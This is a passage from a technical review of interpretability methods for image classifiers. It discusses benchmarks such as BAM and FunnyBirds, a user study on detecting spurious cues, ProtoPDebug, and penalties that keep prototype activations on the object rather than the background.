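Swapping the background can show that a network uses the scene, but it doesn't test whether the network's saliency maps would reveal this. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, designed a benchmark called BAM to test the maps. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images of each combination.

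Yang and Kim trained two networks on the same 100,000 images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. They then removed the object or replaced the scene with grey to check what each network used.

| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

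Each network's accuracy fell to chance when the part of the image it was trained to classify was removed, and improved slightly when the other part was removed. A good saliency map should therefore mark the object much more strongly for the object network than for the scene network. Among the methods tested, Grad-CAM and TCAV showed the largest difference. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the user defines with example images. Guided backpropagation, which traces a score back to the pixels, highlighted the dog's edges even when the dog had little effect on the network's prediction.

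In another test, Yang and Kim designed dog-shaped patches that hardly changed the network's output. A map should give such a patch about as much relevance as the pixels it covers. Most methods gave it much more in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, did better.

BAM also shows when a network learns to use an extra cue. Yang and Kim trained scene classifiers on images with a dog in every bamboo forest and varied how many other scene classes contained dogs. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog reduced accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When six of the ten classes had dogs, accuracy fell from 95% to 81%. When all ten had dogs, it fell by two points. A cue can therefore remain useful even when several classes share it, which supports the concern about shared background prototypes.

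The same design could test prototype networks. A researcher would train two ProtoPNets on BAM, one to classify objects and one to classify scenes, and compare how much their prototype maps overlap the background. If the overlap were not much higher for the scene network, the maps would not reliably show what the prototypes use. *Self-Interpretable Model with Transformation Equivariant Interpretation* (2021) applied BAM to another kind of self-explaining network and reports that most of the maps looked reasonable. But that assessment came from looking at examples, and Yang and Kim found it hard to rank methods that way.

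Yang and Kim acknowledge that a method might do well on BAM but fail on real photographs. But they argue that BAM is an easier test, so a method that fails on it will probably fail on harder images too.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth) avoids cutting and pasting by drawing every picture with a computer program. The dataset has 50,500 images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The program can redraw a picture without the beak or without one background object, leaving no hole. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such pictures are not new to a network when it is tested.

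To measure reliance on the background, Hesse and colleagues remove one background object at a time. They count the object as unimportant if the score for the correct class drops by less than 5%. They also looked at where ProtoPNet's displayed patches fell:

- Of 1,000 patches, 510 included the same body part as the prototype they supposedly matched.
- 26.3% did not touch any part of the bird.
- 18.5% included four or five different parts.

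Hesse and colleagues interpret the patches that show no part of a bird as a sign of poor localisation. This is plausible because the background objects are random and do not help identify the species. The result is good evidence that ProtoPNet's pictures can mislead users, but not that its prototypes depend on the background.

The birds look like toys, so the results might not apply to photographs. Hesse and colleagues also tried real background images and more detailed textures, and their measurements hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore these additions. The measurements could differ if the backgrounds predicted the species, since using them would then help the networks classify the birds.

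### Whether users notice an unexpected cue

An accurate explanation helps only if the user recognises the problem. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

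They first confirmed that a network relied on the cue by adding it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counting how many switched to the class linked with the cue. They called the network "spurious" if more than 85% switched and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for any cue.

Saliency maps generally highlighted the tag when it was in the image, but they did so for normal networks as well. On the dog photographs, the normal network's maps had a similarity of 0.73–0.81 to a map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 means identical. The maps were also unreliable for detecting background blur. When the tag was missing from the image, they did not clearly show that the network relied on it.

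Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants about possible spurious cues. One group saw SmoothGrad maps, another saw TCAV scores, and a third saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction. A control group saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

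| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation was effective when participants did not know about the cues. The ratings are slightly more encouraging, because even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious network one point lower than the normal one. However, a rating of 3 is still not a rejection, and only the group that had both TCAV and a warning gave the spurious network a median below 3. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues, and proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task.

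The study did not include prototype networks, which may have an advantage because a user can look through all the prototypes before the network classifies anything and could find one of a hospital tag. That prototype will probably not appear if the user looks only at the top matches for an image without the tag. A prototype that represents background blur would also be hard to recognise, because its picture might look like an ordinary patch of grass.

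The poor result for influential training images suggests that examples are not always easy to interpret. But unlike prototypes, those images had no marked region, so users had more to search through.

### Removing unwanted prototypes with ProtoPDebug

Once a user has found a background prototype, the simplest remedy is to delete it. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes pruning (removing prototypes) as necessary to keep prototypes on the object. But ProtoPNet's pruning rule had little effect on NICO, AwA2 or the bird images. In the stop-sign experiment, deleting two prototypes also did not remove the yellow square's influence.

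Bontempelli and colleagues developed ProtoPDebug to stop a network from relearning an unwanted cue. For each prototype, a person looks at the training images that it matches most strongly and marks any match that seems to rely on the wrong thing. The method cuts out these regions and adds them to a list of forbidden patches. It then retrains the network with a forgetting loss:

$$\ell_{\text{for}}=\frac1v\sum_{y=1}^{v}\max_{p\in P_y,\,f\in F_y}\text{sim}(f,p)$$

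Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, and $F_y$ contains the features of its forbidden patches. The loss is high when any prototype of a class closely matches a forbidden patch. If the user forbids a branch, for example, the loss penalises the network for learning another prototype that resembles it. The user can also mark good patches, and a second loss encourages the prototypes to keep matching those. The process repeats until the user finds no more problems.

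Bontempelli and colleagues first tested ProtoPDebug on five bird species, three of which had a coloured square in every training image. The test images had no squares. With one forbidden patch for each colour, ProtoPDebug performed as well as a ProtoPNet trained without squares. IAIA-BL, a rival method that penalises prototypes for matching pixels a person has marked as irrelevant, did worse even with these pixels marked in every training image. ProtoPDebug sometimes learned to use water instead of the squares, because the forbidden patches didn't include water.

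They next looked for natural background cues in the 20 species from the background-swapping test, and corrected the five most affected species. ProtoPNet had learned prototypes of branches and sky. After the user forbade the branches for one species, the network learned a prototype of a chain that also appeared in that species' photographs, so the user forbade that too. Correction ended after two rounds.

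In the table, precision is the share of a prototype's strongest activation that falls on the bird. Each species has two prototypes.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.92, 0.91 |
| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.90, 0.90 |
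| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.83 |

The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and more than half of the total gain came from the green violetear, a hummingbird. One of its prototypes had been mostly on the background before it was corrected. For the flycatcher, average precision rose slightly more than for the violetear, but the F1 score rose by only 0.02. Moving a prototype onto the bird therefore does not guarantee a better classifier.

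Bontempelli and colleagues chose these species because the background misled the network most on them, so the average gain would probably be smaller across all 200. They also switched off projection, the step that replaces each prototype with a patch from a training image, because it pulled prototypes towards the unwanted cues. Their prototypes therefore no longer correspond exactly to the training patches that the user sees.

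The method also helped with chest X-rays. Bontempelli and colleagues trained a network to detect COVID-19 and forbade prototypes in obviously wrong places, such as on the patient's arms or outside the body. On images from other sources, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54. This is good evidence that the corrections removed a harmful shortcut, although the network still made many errors. Finding subtler cues inside the lungs would require a medical expert.

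### Training prototypes to stay on the object

Object masks can replace some of this human inspection. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, add a penalty for background activation to a variant of ProtoPNet. For each prototype, they divide the activation outside the object mask by the total activation over the image. With $a_{h,w}$ for the activation in a grid cell and $m_{h,w}$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, this background share is

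$$B=\frac{\sum_{h,w}(1-m_{h,w})\,a_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w}a_{h,w}}$$

The penalty is $\max(0,B-\tau)$, averaged over prototypes and training images, where $B$ is the share of a prototype's activation that falls on the background and $\tau$ is the share that the method tolerates. With $\tau = 0.25$, a prototype with 40% of its activation on the background receives a penalty of 0.15, and one with 20% receives none.

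On CUB, the penalty raised accuracy from 81.57% to 81.69%, or about seven more correct answers among roughly 5,800 test photographs. That is too few to show that the penalty improves classification. The penalty had a larger effect on which body parts the prototypes covered. Lin and Wright's diversity score, which is high when prototypes are spread evenly over different parts with little overlap, rose from 0.277 to 0.427.

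Lin and Wright varied the threshold and found the best accuracy, 82.02%, at 0.20 to 0.25. Thresholds below 0.10 reduced performance. They suggest that a strict penalty removes useful features at the edge of the bird. This is plausible because one grid cell can contain both a wing tip and the leaves behind it, so penalising that cell discourages the network from using the wing tip.

Another possible reason is that the background helps to identify birds in CUB. A gull is more likely than a woodpecker to appear over the sea in both the training and test photographs. Some tolerance for background would then raise accuracy on CUB but make the network less reliable in new places. Testing each threshold on birds with swapped backgrounds would distinguish this from the explanation based on edges.

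Mask quality also matters. *ProtoMask*, which builds its prototypes from segmented regions, reports that performance depended on the segmentation method. A poor mask could exclude a beak or include a branch, and a penalty based on it would then discourage prototypes from using the beak or allow them to use the branch.

The penalty can also miss a prototype that relies on the background, because it uses the activation summed over the image, whereas the prototype's score depends only on the strongest match. Suppose a prototype has an activation of 5 in one background cell, 1 in each of 15 cells on the bird, and 0 everywhere else. The background share is 5/20, or 0.25, so a threshold of 0.25 gives no penalty, even though the whole score comes from the background cell.

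A more serious objection is that even after the match moves onto the bird, the matched features may still encode the scene. Lin and Wright's network is especially vulnerable to this problem because it applies self-attention before comparing the image with the prototypes. The penalty would treat a match on the bird's head as correct even if the score depended on information from the surrounding water.

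Encoding each region separately would prevent this mixing. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept bottleneck model that cuts the image into segments, encodes each one without the rest of the photograph, and adds up the segments' contributions to the class score. On Waterbirds, the model's worst-group accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 65.1% for the best of the other concept bottleneck models tested.

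Even with that improvement, the model still misclassifies more than a quarter of the worst group. Separate encoding keeps information about the lake out of the bird's segment, but the lake can have its own segment, and the classifier can give it a large weight. In a prototype network, the equivalent would be a water prototype that the user can see and remove, which is easier to correct than a head prototype with a hidden dependence on water.
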